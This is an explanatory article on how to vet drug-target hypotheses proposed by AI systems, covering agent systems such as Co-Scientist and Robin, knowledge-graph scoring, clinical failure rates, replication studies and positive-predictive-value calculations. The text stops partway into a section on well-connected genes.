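# Vetting AI-proposed drug targets and mechanisms

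## Drug targets, machine-proposed hypotheses and what vetting must decide

A drug target is the molecule in the body, usually a protein, through which a drug works. Statins, for example, lower cholesterol by blocking an enzyme that the liver needs to make it. Most new drug projects begin by choosing a target, and there are many candidates. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, and about 4,500 of those look reachable by a drug, but all the drugs on the market act on just 716 targets, according to The Manila Times' *Target Identification and Assessment in the Era of AI* (2026).

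Scientists have long chosen drug targets using genetics, laboratory work and extensive reading. AI systems now propose targets too. *A Framework for Autonomous AI-Driven Drug Discovery* describes a test of a system that combines a language model with a graph of biological data. Given a one-sentence request for a new cancer target in the Wnt pathway, a chain of signals inside cells, the system returned three candidates in under ten minutes. Testing even one of them in a laboratory takes far longer. Vetting means deciding which proposals to believe, then which to fund, and eventually which to test in patients.

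### The parts of a target hypothesis

A target hypothesis is the claim that changing a given target in a given direction will help a given group of patients with a given disease. A protein and a disease alone are not specific enough to test. The hypothesis normally comes with a mechanism, the causal chain by which acting on the target is supposed to change the disease.

Robin, a system of language-model agents from the research organisation FutureHouse, produced a hypothesis whose parts are easy to identify. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, gave the system the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin proposed blocking rho kinase (ROCK), an enzyme that helps control the cell's internal skeleton. Blocking it should make the cells of the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer that supports the light-sensing cells, better at engulfing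 debris, and that should protect sight. The target is ROCK, the direction is inhibition, the disease is dry macular degeneration, and the mechanism is better clearing of debris. The patients are people with the disease, presumably those who still have cells to save.

Each of these parts can be wrong while the others are right. For example, the proposed target can be wrong even if the drug works, because few drugs act on only one protein. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the company BenevolentAI used a database of biological links to pick out baricitinib, which blocks a family of enzymes called Janus kinases. The company chose baricitinib because it also blocks AAK1 and GAK, two proteins involved in the virus's entry into cells (Furukawa, Uchida and Kishimoto, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery and Development*). Trials found a benefit, but this doesn't settle which target produced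 it, because Janus kinases help to drive inflammation and blocking them could also have helped patients.

A mistake about direction is worse, because it can make a treatment harmful. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) reports statistical evidence, generated by an AI system of the same name, that high blood levels of the enzyme SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart muscle. A company that remembered only that SOD2 "is linked to" heart scarring might try to develop an inhibitor, which would do damage if the finding is right.

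Researchers had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for wet macular degeneration, in which unwanted blood vessels grow. The argument for using them in the dry form concerns debris instead, so good evidence about the wet form would lend it little support.

Vetting a proposed drug target includes checking which patients the proposal is for, which is easy to forget. Google's Co-Scientist, another system of language-model agents, suggested the melanoma drug binimetinib for acute myeloid leukaemia. The drug on its own had already had little effect in a Phase 2 trial in people with relapsed disease, a RAS mutation and many earlier treatments. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system proposed newly diagnosed patients instead. In a separate analysis in the same paper, however, Co-Scientist proposed frail patients with many earlier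 treatments, a group much closer to the one in the Phase 2 trial. The two proposals have the same drug, target and disease, but a trial of one could fail and a trial of the other succeed because the patients differ.

A mechanism can be correct and still not be enough for a drug to work well. Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech*, a 2026 system, examined a trial of the drug vixarelimab in ulcerative colitis. In this system, a coordinating agent assigns analyses to specialist agents, and a reviewing agent checks them. The drug had limited effect, and the analysis offers redundancy as a possible explanation, because related signals may produce the same effect as the one the drug blocks. This explanation is also a hypothesis that needs testing.

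### From target to approval

A company that accepts a target hypothesis commits to it gradually. Biologists first switch the gene off in cells or animals and look for the effect that the hypothesis predicts. If the company drops the idea at this point, it has lost little more than laboratory time. Chemists then look for a molecule that acts on the target and alter it repeatedly until it is potent, selective and able to reach the right tissue. For a drug that acts on the brain, Furukawa and colleagues estimate that this typically takes four and a half to five years and thousands of compounds. Animal safety studies and manufacturing follow.

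In Phase 1, investigators give the drug to people for the first time, usually a few dozen healthy volunteers, mainly to learn what dose is safe. Phase 2 tests it in patients with the disease, often a few hundred. Phase 3 can involve thousands and costs by far the most. A regulator then decides whether to approve the drug.

The hypothesis comes first in this sequence but, for most diseases, gets its first real test only in Phase 2. A drug can hit its target as intended, pass the safety studies, be well tolerated by healthy volunteers and still do nothing for the disease. Russell points out in *AI-powered target identification* that a wrong target usually fails only after years of spending on chemistry, toxicology and trials. Development takes 10 to 15 years and costs between $1.1 billion and $2.6 billion per approved drug, counting the failures, and only 7.9% of the drugs that enter Phase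 1 are approved.

Repurposing, which means finding a new use for an existing drug, shortens development. The molecule already exists and doctors know much about its safety, so a repurposed drug often reaches the market in 3 to 12 years. This saves money, but it also means the drug is tested in patients sooner, with fewer stages at which to catch a bad idea. Many of the best-known proposals from language-model agents are for repurposing, including Robin's and several of Co-Scientist's.

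### Ranked lists and scores

A generator is any AI system that proposes target hypotheses. Its output is a ranked list, a score or a written argument, and each form makes different errors hard to detect.

Ranked lists come from knowledge graphs, databases that connect genes, drugs and diseases by labelled links such as "associated with". A model learns patterns in the existing links and then scores how plausible the missing ones are, a task known as link prediction. The gene–disease or drug–disease pairs with the highest scores go to the top of the list. Early work with Hetionet, an open graph, showed that the method could pick out sensible pairs, and a newer model, TxGNN, extends it to diseases with no treatment in the graph. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a graph called CoV-KGE yielded 41 candidate drugs.

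A gene may rank high on such a list for reasons that have little to do with biology. Scientists study some genes far more than others, and much-studied genes have more links in the graph, which can raise their rank on every list. The graph may also already contain the answer as a reversed link, so the model appears to predict a connection that it has only looked up. Furukawa and colleagues recommend checks for both problems. Even when a list identifies the right gene, "associated with" doesn't indicate whether a drug should raise or lower that gene's activity. Russell adds that a graph can reveal only connections that are already somewhere in its data, so it is a poor guide to biology that nobody has yet described.

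Scores come from models of biological measurements, and some of these models start from genetics. Studies of large populations find stretches of the genome where small DNA differences are associated with a disease, but one stretch often contains several genes. A locus-to-gene model scores each gene by how likely it is to be responsible. Russell reports that genes that score highly in one such model are more than eight times as likely to be known drug targets as expected by chance, though some elaborate methods do only modestly better than choosing the nearest gene.

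Other models use gene expression, meaning which genes a cell has switched on and how strongly. *Computer-aided drug discovery* describes FRoGS, which compares expression patterns to predict which protein a drug acts on. *New thinking for the next generation of antimalarials* describes PandaOmics, Insilico Medicine's platform, which combines several layers of such data with networks of interacting genes and ranks the genes by their connection to a disease. Images of cells can serve the same purpose. Researchers switch off one gene and photograph the cells under a microscope, and a model measures whether the cells now look more like healthy or diseased ones.

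The final output is a score, which leaves out most of what a vetter wants to know. A gene's activity may have changed because of the disease, in which case a drug against it would treat an effect of the disease rather than its cause. The cells in the dataset may come from the wrong tissue. A score of 0.8 also can't be read as an 80% chance of being right unless someone has compared past scores with later findings.

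### Language-model agents

Agents deliver prose, with citations. The best documented is Google's, which first appeared as the "AI co-scientist" and now goes by Co-Scientist. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an AI co-scientist*, give the fullest account of its workings. A scientist types in a research goal and any constraints. Several agents, all running on Google's Gemini model but with different instructions, then divide the work:

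- The Generation agent searches the web for papers and drafts hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between experts.
- The Reflection agent reviews the drafts. It discards obvious failures, compares the rest with the literature, and breaks a hypothesis into assumptions that it checks one by one.
- The Ranking agent sets hypotheses against each other in a tournament.
- The Proximity agent groups similar ideas, which helps to arrange the matches and remove duplicates.
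- The Evolution agent writes new versions of the leading ideas. These do not replace the originals and have to compete like any other entry.
- The Meta-review agent summarises recurring faults, and the system adds that summary to the other agents' instructions for the next round.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every new hypothesis starts at 1200. A language model compares two hypotheses, after a simulated debate if they rank high, and picks a winner. The winner's rating rises and the loser's falls. In the standard chess formula, a player with a lead of *d* points wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. For a hypothesis, this is the chance that the judging model will prefer it, which is different from the chance that it is true.

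There is some evidence that the system's ratings track accuracy. Gottweis and colleagues tested it on hard science questions with known answers and found that higher-rated answers were more often correct; the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. But judging an answer to a settled question is much easier than judging a new claim about a disease. Across 203 research goals, the ratings also kept rising as the system ran for longer, and on 15 difficult biomedical goals they overtook the ratings of experts' own best guesses. The system did all of this scoring itself, and the developers warn that it may reward qualities unrelated to accuracy.

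Human judges were less enthusiastic. Gottweis and colleagues report that when experts ranked the output of four AI systems on 11 research goals, Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36. Each system would have averaged about 2.5 if the experts had ranked at random.

Robin has a narrower workflow. It starts from the name of a disease, lists ten possible causal mechanisms and drafts a laboratory test for each. A language model compares the tests in pairs to choose one. Robin then proposes 30 drugs to try in that test and ranks them in a tournament. Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, needs a dataset as well as a question. It runs data analyses and literature searches in parallel for up to 12 hours and reads an average of 1,500 papers per run. It then writes three or four reports in which every statement cites a paper or a piece of code.

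Companies and laboratories are already using these tools. Google DeepMind (2026) has opened Co-Scientist to individual researchers under the name Hypothesis Generation. The drug company Incyte is applying Kosmos first to target discovery, validation and moving findings from the laboratory to patients, according to BioPharm International's *Incyte Partners with Edison Scientific to Integrate AI Across Drug Discovery* (2026).

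A written argument can read equally well whether its evidence is strong or weak. Robin searched about 550 papers to reach the ROCK idea. When Ghareeb and colleagues traced the source of its first ROCK inhibitor, they found one paper in which that drug helped human retinal cells to engulf material. They reasonably take this as a sign that Robin can pick out a neglected insight, but it also means that much of the argument depends on that one result being correct. The agent's reading of new data also needs checking. Robin's analysis of its favoured drug found a 7.5-fold effect in cells, whereas a human analysis found a 1.75-fold effect.

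Citations are of limited help in vetting. Mitchener and colleagues asked experts to check 102 statements from three Kosmos reports. The experts could reproduce 85.5% of the statements about data and confirm 82.1% of those about the literature, but they judged only 57.9% (11 of 19) of the statements that interpreted the two together to be accurate. The last figure is rough because the sample is small, but a target hypothesis is this kind of interpretation.

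Agents also inherit the gaps and errors in their sources. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers, has access to few negative results and may pass on findings that do not replicate. It can also invent facts. Robin can draw on *Open Targets*, a public database that combines several kinds of evidence into target–disease scores, so it may repeat a faulty score as a confident claim. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) points out that both Robin and Co-Scientist choose hypotheses using a language model's judgement rather than a calculated probability. Whoever vets a proposal therefore has to estimate how likely it is to be correct.

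### Proposing a target and designing a molecule

The phrase "AI-discovered drug" covers both proposing a target, which means making a claim about a disease, and designing a molecule that acts on a target somebody has already chosen. A company can design an excellent molecule for a target that turns out to be useless.

DSP-1181, from the companies Exscientia and Sumitomo Dainippon, reached Phase 1 in 2020 after less than a year of exploratory research and about 350 compounds. The speed came from the chemistry, as pharmacologists had known the drug's target, a serotonin receptor, for decades. Much of the current investment also goes to molecule design. Dogum's *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* lists $5 billion for Isomorphic Labs and its drug-design engine, and $25 million for PsiThera, whose leading project is a pill against TNFα, the target of some of the best-selling drugs in history.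 In one project, Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a target, the enzyme TNIK, and to design a molecule for a lung-scarring disease.

Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, notes that AI drugs have tended to do better than others in Phase 1, but that the advantage may not last. Phase 1 largely tests the molecule, so a good record there is weak evidence that machines choose good targets.

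### What vetting must decide

There are now so many proposed targets that choosing among them has become harder than finding them. Foley & Lardner's *Patent analysis is increasingly shaping AI-driven target and drug candidate selection* quotes a 2026 review on the central trade-off between targets with plenty of evidence, which are safer, and novel ones, which may offer more to patients who have no good treatment. An organisation facing that trade-off must make a series of decisions, and it makes sense to start with the cheapest.

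1. How likely is the hypothesis to be right before anyone tests it, given how ideas of its kind have fared?
2. Do the links and papers behind it hold up when someone traces them to their sources?
3. Does the claim survive a test on data that already exist?
4. Which of the remaining hypotheses should get the limited laboratory time?
5. What experiment could prove the hypothesis wrong, and which of its parts would that experiment test?
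6. What result will end the project, and who will write that down before the work starts?
7. Once patients have taken the drug, which of the earlier judgements were mistaken?

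## Estimating how likely a proposed target is to be right

The record of earlier drug projects gives a low starting estimate for any new proposal. Most drugs that enter trials fail, often because they don't help patients enough. Other researchers also fail to reproduce many of the laboratory findings that led to these drugs.

### How often drugs fail in trials

Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* covers drug programmes between 2014 and 2023. Of the programmes that entered each phase, 47% got through Phase 1, 28% through Phase 2 and 55% through Phase 3. Of those submitted for approval, 92% eventually reached the market. Multiplying the four rates gives an overall success rate of 6.7%, a little below the 7.9% that Russell reports.

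The rate was 10.4% in 2014, according to pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling*, and IQVIA (2026) found that success rates held steady in 2025. Some of the decline is harmless or even healthy. Norstella points out that companies now measure biological effects earlier and stop drugs that show none, and also drop drugs likely to be neither first nor best in a crowded market. The figures also depend on the method. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, give 10% as the usual benchmark and warn of biases in the phase-by-phase method. The difference between 7% and 10% hardly matters for vetting.

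The disease matters more. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, the longer version of the same analysis, puts the chance of approval for a drug entering Phase 1 at 19.1% for blood disorders, 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for respiratory disease.

Hingorani, Kuan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics*, identify lack of efficacy, meaning that the drug does too little for the disease, as the major cause of failure in trials. Its exact share is harder to establish. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, collected 36 sets of data on why drugs failed between 1963 and 2016. On average, 77% of failures had biological causes, a category that combines efficacy, safety and how the body absorbs and clears the drug. Efficacy alone must therefore account for less than 77%. Most of the remaining failures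 had commercial or strategic causes.

Filipova and colleagues conclude that animal tests predict human results poorly. Several of them work for organisations that promote or develop alternatives to animal testing, though they registered their methods in advance. Groenen replied that economics and companies' decisions about clinical development explain much of the failure. Their reply to Groenen, *Six decades of evidence*, disputes this. Groenen's suggestion deserves some weight in vetting, because a trial with the wrong dose or the wrong patients can fail even when the target is right.

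An approval rate is only a rough guide to how many targets are correct. Commercial decisions and badly designed trials push it below the true share of drugs with correct targets. But the drugs in these figures had already passed years of laboratory and animal testing, so the share is probably lower among newly proposed targets than among drugs in Phase 1.

### Whether published findings replicate

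Generators and the people who check their proposals both take much of their evidence from published papers. Before drug companies spend money on a target, they routinely try to replicate the published experiments, repeating them with new data to see whether the results hold. Two companies have described what they found.

In 2011, scientists at Bayer HealthCare compared published data on potential targets with the company's own results in 67 projects, most of them in cancer. According to a 2012 commentary by Begley and Ellis, they could validate only about 25% of the published studies well enough to continue. They also did not find that data were significantly more reliable when more papers or more independent groups supported a target. This is a problem for any generator designed to treat a large literature as strong evidence.

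Begley and Ellis reported that scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen, where Begley had worked, tried over about a decade to confirm the findings of 53 "landmark" cancer papers and succeeded with six, or 11%. When they couldn't confirm a finding, they tried to contact the original authors, exchange materials and repeat the work under the authors' direction, occasionally in the authors' laboratory. The six confirmed papers came from researchers who had paid close attention to controls, materials and bias, and described their complete data. Some of the unconfirmed papers had led to hundreds of further papers that built on the original claim without testing it. A knowledge graph would record many of those further papers as additional links.

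These two reports are very influential, but nobody outside the companies can check them. *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* (Kane and Kimmelman, 2021) notes that neither company formally defined reproducibility, identified the experiments or explained how it had repeated them. Amgen also chose papers that described something completely new, and such papers are riskier than average. It tested the findings in additional models, so a real result that held only under narrow conditions could have counted as a failure. The 11% figure shows how often surprising claims were solid enough for one company to build on, and it would be a mistake to apply it to all biology.

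The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020, was a public attempt to replicate findings from high-impact papers published from 2010 to 2012. One of these papers reported a computational prediction that the heartburn drug cimetidine might treat lung cancer. Other scientists reviewed each experimental plan before the laboratory work began, so the replicators could not quietly change the plan to suit the results.

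*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) explains why a project that planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers completed only 50, from 23 papers. None of the 193 experiments had a published description complete enough to repeat without asking the original authors for details. The authors were no help or didn't reply for 32% of the experiments, and only four experiments had any underlying data already public. An agent that cites a paper like these usually has even less information than the replicators did, because it can't write to the authors.

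The completed experiments covered 158 effects. The original papers had reported 136 of these as positive, meaning that a treatment or a gene appeared to make a difference. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) found that these positive effects were usually much weaker in the replications, where the median effect was 85% smaller. The typical gap between treated and untreated groups was about three standard deviations (a measure of how much individual results vary) in the original experiments and less than half of one in the replications.

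Whether an effect "replicated" depends on the definition, so Errington and colleagues used several. Of the 97 positive effects with suitable data, 39 (40%) met at least three of five yes-or-no criteria, as did 12 of 15 findings of no effect (80%). The most lenient criterion required only that the replication's result be in the same direction as the original, and 79% of the positive effects met it, though 50% would do so by chance. For seven of the 97, the replication found a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction.

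Only 12% of positive effects from animal experiments were statistically significant in the same direction when repeated, compared with 54% for work in cells and other non-animal systems. The effects shrank by similar proportions in both groups, however. Errington and colleagues attribute the gap to the original effects, which were smaller in animals and so less likely to be significant when repeated. A small original effect is therefore a better warning sign than the use of animals. The original animal experiments also lacked basic protections against bias. None reported blinding, which keeps researchers from knowing which animals received the treatment, and only one of 15 reported assigning animals to groups at random.

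A failed replication doesn't disprove a finding, since the second laboratory may have made a mistake or the effect may need conditions that nobody wrote down. The papers the project tested are also well over a decade old and all concern cancer, but results elsewhere have been no more encouraging. Errington and colleagues describe an institute for the nerve disease ALS that tested more than 100 drugs in a mouse model where earlier research had reported benefits, and found that none worked. In a spinal cord injury programme, two of 12 replications clearly reproduced the original result.

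### Holding up in the laboratory and carrying over to patients

A finding can replicate in mice and still be useless in people. A vetter has to estimate both the risk that the finding won't replicate and the risk that it won't apply to people, and these risks call for different remedies.

Kane and Kimmelman call it an "unforced error" to act on a laboratory result that isn't real. Eight of the compounds from the ALS mouse studies had gone into clinical trials that involved thousands of participants and cost millions, and all eight failed. Carefully repeating the mouse experiment might have prevented those trials. The trials also taught researchers little about whether the mouse model resembles the human disease, because the drugs had probably never worked in the mice.

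Failures that occur because animal results don't carry over to humans are harder to avoid. Many Alzheimer's drugs were based on the hypothesis that a protein called amyloid starts the disease, and their failures partly reflect uncertainty about what causes Alzheimer's. Repeating the animal work more carefully would not have removed that uncertainty. Kane and Kimmelman regard such failures as natural and informative, provided the trials are well designed.

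*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reviewed treatments for acute injuries that researchers had studied in small rodents. Of 83 drug therapies, only three (3.6%) won approval as new drugs for the condition tested in the animals. Because the numbers are small, the uncertainty range is wide, from 1.2% to 10.1%. Counting approvals for other conditions and in single regions raises the figure to 49%. Some of the animal results may also have been wrong from the start, and the review can't separate those failures from the others.

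Suppose, for illustration, that half of all published findings replicate, that a fifth of those lead to a useful treatment, and that findings which don't replicate never do. One finding in ten would then lead to a useful treatment. If a company repeated every experiment and discarded the findings that failed to replicate, the success rate among the rest would double to one in five. Only evidence closer to the human disease, such as human genetics, could improve on that.

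### Preclinical research as a diagnostic test

Kane and Kimmelman compare preclinical research as a whole to a diagnostic test. Scientists test hypotheses in experiments and publish the results. A positive result is a paper that convinces experts the idea deserves further development. As with a medical test, some positives are wrong, and the share that are wrong depends partly on how common the condition is among the people tested.

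Three quantities determine how far to trust a positive result. The base rate, *b*, is the share of hypotheses that are true before the test. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of true hypotheses that pass, and specificity, *c*, is the share of false ones that fail. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of passing hypotheses that are true:

PPV = *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*))

The numerator is the share of all proposals that are both true and pass. The denominator adds the false proposals that pass.

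Suppose, for illustration, that a generator produces 200 target hypotheses, of which 5% are true, and that a laboratory tests each one with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. Eight of the 10 true hypotheses pass, as do 19 of the 190 false ones. Only 8 of the 27 passing targets are real, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is about 30%. Most of the passing targets are false, even though the test rejects 90% of false hypotheses, because false hypotheses outnumbered true ones 19 to 1 before testing.

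A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. If the second test, like the first, passes 80% of true hypotheses and 10% of false ones, each pass multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by eight. The odds start at 1 to 19, rise to 8 to 19 after one pass and reach 64 to 19 after two, which is a PPV of 77%.

| Illustrative case | True hypotheses passing | False hypotheses passing | PPV |
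|---|---|---|---|
| 200 proposals, 5% true, one test | 8 | 19 | 30% |
| The same, plus a second independent test | 6.4 | 1.9 | 77% |
| The same, plus a second test that repeats every error of the first | 8 | 19 | 30% |
| The same, plus a second test that repeats half of the false passes | 6.4 | 10.45 | 38% |
| 2,000 proposals, 1% true, one test | 16 | 198 | 7.5% |
| 2,000 proposals, 1% true, two independent tests | 12.8 | 19.8 | 39% |

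Two tests that seem independent may share a flaw. If an antibody binds the wrong protein, another laboratory that uses the same antibody will probably get the same misleading result. Errington and colleagues point out more generally that one design flaw can invalidate an original experiment and every replication of it. In the fourth row of the table, half of the false passes come from a fault that both tests share. These pass again automatically, so the second test raises the PPV only from 30% to 38%. Two language-model agents that have read the same papers are also unlikely to be independent, so their agreement should count for much less than a second experiment of a different kind.

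The rows with 2,000 proposals show what can happen when a generator makes ideas easy to produce. A longer list usually includes weaker candidates, and here the share of true ones falls to 1%. The list still contains 20 true hypotheses, twice as many as the shorter one, and twice as many true ones pass. But the laboratory now has 214 passing hypotheses to follow up instead of 27, or about 13 for every true one that passes. A company with plenty of cheap, independent tests might accept that. The shorter list is better for most companies, which can afford to follow up only a few targets.

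When true hypotheses are rare, improving specificity usually helps more than improving sensitivity. In the 200-proposal example, the PPV starts at 30%. Raising sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it to only 32%, while raising specificity from 0.9 to 0.95 instead increases it to 46%.

### How good the test has been in practice

Kane and Kimmelman used the cancer project to estimate a real PPV. Of the 17 replication studies that the project had published in full, five reproduced important parts of the original paper, six gave mixed results, four failed and two were impossible to interpret. Kane and Kimmelman assumed that half of the mixed results would hold up if repeated again, which gives eight successes out of 17, or 47%.

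They consider this figure generous because laboratories that were confident in their work may have been more willing to help the project, which would make the completed studies unusually reliable. They therefore made a second estimate that counts every unfinished study as a failure, much as some clinical trial analyses include people who dropped out. That estimate is 16%, or eight successes out of the 50 papers originally planned.

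The data allow a figure below the 16% that Kane and Kimmelman call a lower bound. The 16% counts half of the mixed results as successes, and counting them all as failures would give 10%. But the 16% also seems too harsh, because many studies ended over money or missing materials, and Errington and colleagues found no consistent link between the sharing of materials and successful replication. The mixed results affect the higher estimate, 47%, even more. It is best read as the middle of a wide range, from 29% if all six mixed results count as failures to 65% if they all count as successes.

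A PPV depends partly on what share of the tested hypotheses are true, so it can't by itself measure how informative the test was. Nobody knows that share for cancer research. Kane and Kimmelman assumed that it is 10% and that 99% of the hypotheses the test rejects are false. With a PPV of 47%, these figures imply a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 88%. A true hypothesis would then be eight times as likely to pass as a false one, which they class as moderate evidence. The illustrative test in the table has the same ratio, so its numbers are roughly as generous as their more favourable estimate.

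With a PPV of 16%, the ratio falls to 1.7, and a positive paper would raise a hypothesis's chance of being true from 5% to only about 8%. The assumed base rate matters just as much. If 30% of the hypotheses had been true at the start, a PPV of 47% would imply a ratio of only 2, because 47% is not far above 30%. The assumption about rejected hypotheses doesn't change the ratio, only how the errors divide between true hypotheses that fail and false ones that pass.

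All of these figures measure how often experiments replicate in the same laboratory systems. The share of hypotheses that are true in patients must be lower, unless findings that fail to replicate in the laboratory tend to succeed in people.

### Choosing a base rate

The formula requires a starting value for *b*, which Hingorani and colleagues derived from first principles. They considered every pairing of 20,000 human genes with 10,000 diseases, 200 million pairs in all, and assumed that about 100 genes help to cause each disease. A pair chosen at random would therefore have a 1 in 200 chance of being causal, a base rate of 0.5%.

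They then assumed that scientists test random pairs with a sensitivity of 0.8 and the usual 5% false positive rate, which would make 92.6% of positive results false. This estimate depends heavily on the figure of 100 causal genes per disease, which is a guess. With 1,000 causal genes, about 54% of positive results would be false, and with ten, over 99% would be.

Hingorani and colleagues acknowledge that some of their other assumptions are too simple. For example, they assume that drugs fail in trials only because the target is wrong, and that each protein has a single function. They also leave out antimicrobial drugs and drugs aimed at mutations within tumours. Scientists don't choose targets at random either, although Hingorani and colleagues calculate that the industry's success rate is only slightly better than random choice would produce. Their 0.5% is a reasonable lower bound for a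 proposal with nothing in its favour.

For simplicity, Kane and Kimmelman chose a more hopeful base rate of 10% for hypotheses that scientists already take seriously. They expect the rate to vary with how well people understand a disease, from very low in Alzheimer's to fairly high in haemophilia, where the causes are well known. The same mechanism-based reasoning therefore deserves less trust for Alzheimer's than for haemophilia.

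The evidence is mixed on how well experienced scientists can estimate a target's chance of being right. Kane and Kimmelman cite studies, some of them Kimmelman's own, in which preclinical researchers couldn't predict which experiments would replicate, and cancer specialists did worse than chance at predicting which treatments would work in trials. The way researchers presented the evidence also influenced the specialists' predictions, which is worrying when an agent presents the evidence in a fluent argument. Groups of experts have done better at predicting replication in psychology and the social sciences.

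No single base rate fits every AI proposal, so it makes sense to calculate with a range. A hypothesis that starts with a 0.5% chance of being true has about a 4% chance after passing the illustrative test once, while one that starts at 10% has a 47% chance. If a company would fund the project at 47% but not at 4%, the base rate is the main thing it needs to debate. In the long run, the company's best guide to that rate is its own record of how similarly ranked proposals from the same generator turned out.

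### The cost of rejecting a good idea

Stricter testing also rejects more true hypotheses. In the 200-proposal example, the first test rejects two of the ten true hypotheses, and the second rejects another 1.6 on average. By the time the PPV reaches 77%, more than a third of the true hypotheses have been lost.

Such losses are hard to notice. After the first test, the company has rejected 173 hypotheses, of which 171 were false. It could review its rejections and be satisfied that nearly 99% were correct, even though it had discarded a fifth of the true hypotheses.

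Kane and Kimmelman argue that these false negatives deserve much more attention than they get. They borrow the statistician Jerzy Neyman's example of X-ray screening for tuberculosis. A healthy person who tests positive has an anxious wait for further tests, while a sick person who tests negative misses early treatment and may infect others. In drug research, later experiments and trials can catch a false positive, but when someone drops a good idea, no later step catches the mistake, and patients go without a treatment that might have saved them.

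How long a mistaken rejection lasts depends on who else is working on the disease. In lung cancer, a rival laboratory may pick up an idea that another has rejected. For childhood cancers and neglected tropical diseases, there may be no rival. Kane and Kimmelman conclude that the right level of strictness depends partly on such social facts and on the moral weight of each error. They also warn that demanding stronger statistical evidence would require larger experiments. Scientists would then test fewer hypotheses with the same animals, tissue and staff, and patients would not benefit from the ideas left untested.

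This is a good argument for being lenient where tests are cheap and a later check exists, and stricter as the next step gets more expensive. It is a weaker argument for sending doubtful drugs into trials, where a false positive exposes patients to risk and takes money and volunteers from better candidates.

Nobody knows how many good ideas preclinical research rejects. We can't estimate the number from the cancer project, because it covered papers with positive claims, and the few null effects it repeated came from papers that mostly reported successes. Many negative results are never published. Kane and Kimmelman cite one estimate that only 58% of animal studies are eventually published. A generator trained on the literature therefore often can't distinguish an untested idea from one that failed in an unpublished experiment, let alone from one that failed because the experiment was poor.

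Kane and Kimmelman suggest measuring the loss by having laboratories repeat the early experiments behind treatments that later proved to work. The laboratories wouldn't know which experiments those were, and the measure would be how many "fail". A company could do something similar on a smaller scale by adding the targets of successful drugs, unidentified, to the batches it tests. If three out of ten of those fail, it can estimate its sensitivity at roughly 70%, at least for targets that resemble past successes.

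## Checking the knowledge-graph links behind a proposal

Each link in a knowledge graph represents a published or measured finding, and some of those findings are wrong. A proposal can therefore seem better supported than it is when dozens of links connect the gene to the disease. Checking the links takes reading and computing time but no laboratory work, so it makes sense to do it before any experiment.

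### How a link gets into the graph

A link such as "Parkinson's disease – associates – LRRK2" can come from an expert curator, a laboratory screen, or software that scans papers.

Curation is slow and selective. *The Reactome Knowledgebase 2026* (Ragueneau, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes a database of the molecular reactions in human cells. Its curators pick a few authoritative papers for each reaction, rely on at least two independent expert views where they can, and send the result to outside reviewers. In a laboratory screen, by contrast, researchers test thousands of protein pairs in the same way, whether or not anyone already finds those proteins interesting.

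Text mining is much faster. SemRep, a program from the US National Library of Medicine, uses rules of grammar and a large medical vocabulary to extract statements such as "drug X treats disease Y" from the abstracts of biomedical papers (Kilicoglu, Rosemblat and colleagues, 2020, *Broad-coverage biomedical relation extraction with SemRep*). In *Time-resolved evaluation of compound repositioning predictions on a text-mined knowledge network*, Mayers, Li and colleagues (2019) built a graph from a public database of SemRep's output, which then held more than 21 million distinct statements.

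Many knowledge graphs mix links curated by experts with links found by text mining. Hetionet combines 29 public databases into about 2.2 million links among 47,000 genes, diseases, drugs and other entities. Its "associates" links between diseases and genes include both kinds, stored in the same form.

### How a model scores a missing link

Many link-prediction models represent each entity and each relation (a type of link, such as "associates") by an embedding, which is a list of numbers. TransE, one of the earliest of these models and still a competitive one, treats the numbers as positions in space and a relation as a step from one position to another. If a gene is associated with a disease, then starting at the disease and taking the "associates" step should lead to somewhere near the gene. For a first entity **h**, a relation **r** and a second entity **t**,

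score = −‖**h** + **r** − **t**‖

The bars stand for distance. A score can't be higher than zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more plausible the link.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. The disease is at (1, 2) and the "associates" step is (3, 1), so the step leads to (4, 3). Gene A is at (4, 2), one unit from that point, and scores −1. Gene B is at (1, −1), which is 3 units away in one direction and 4 in the other, or 5 in a straight line, so it scores −5 and the model ranks it below gene A.

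The software learns the positions during training. It takes each known link, makes false versions by swapping in random entities, and adjusts the positions so that the known link scores better than the false ones. Some of the "false" links may be true but undiscovered. To find genes for a disease, the software scores every gene and sorts the list. A score of −1 means nothing by itself and can't be meaningfully compared with a score from a different kind of model.

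A gene with many links takes part in many more of these adjustments than a gene with few, so the model may learn mainly which genes are well connected.

### Well-connected genes rank high for almost any disease

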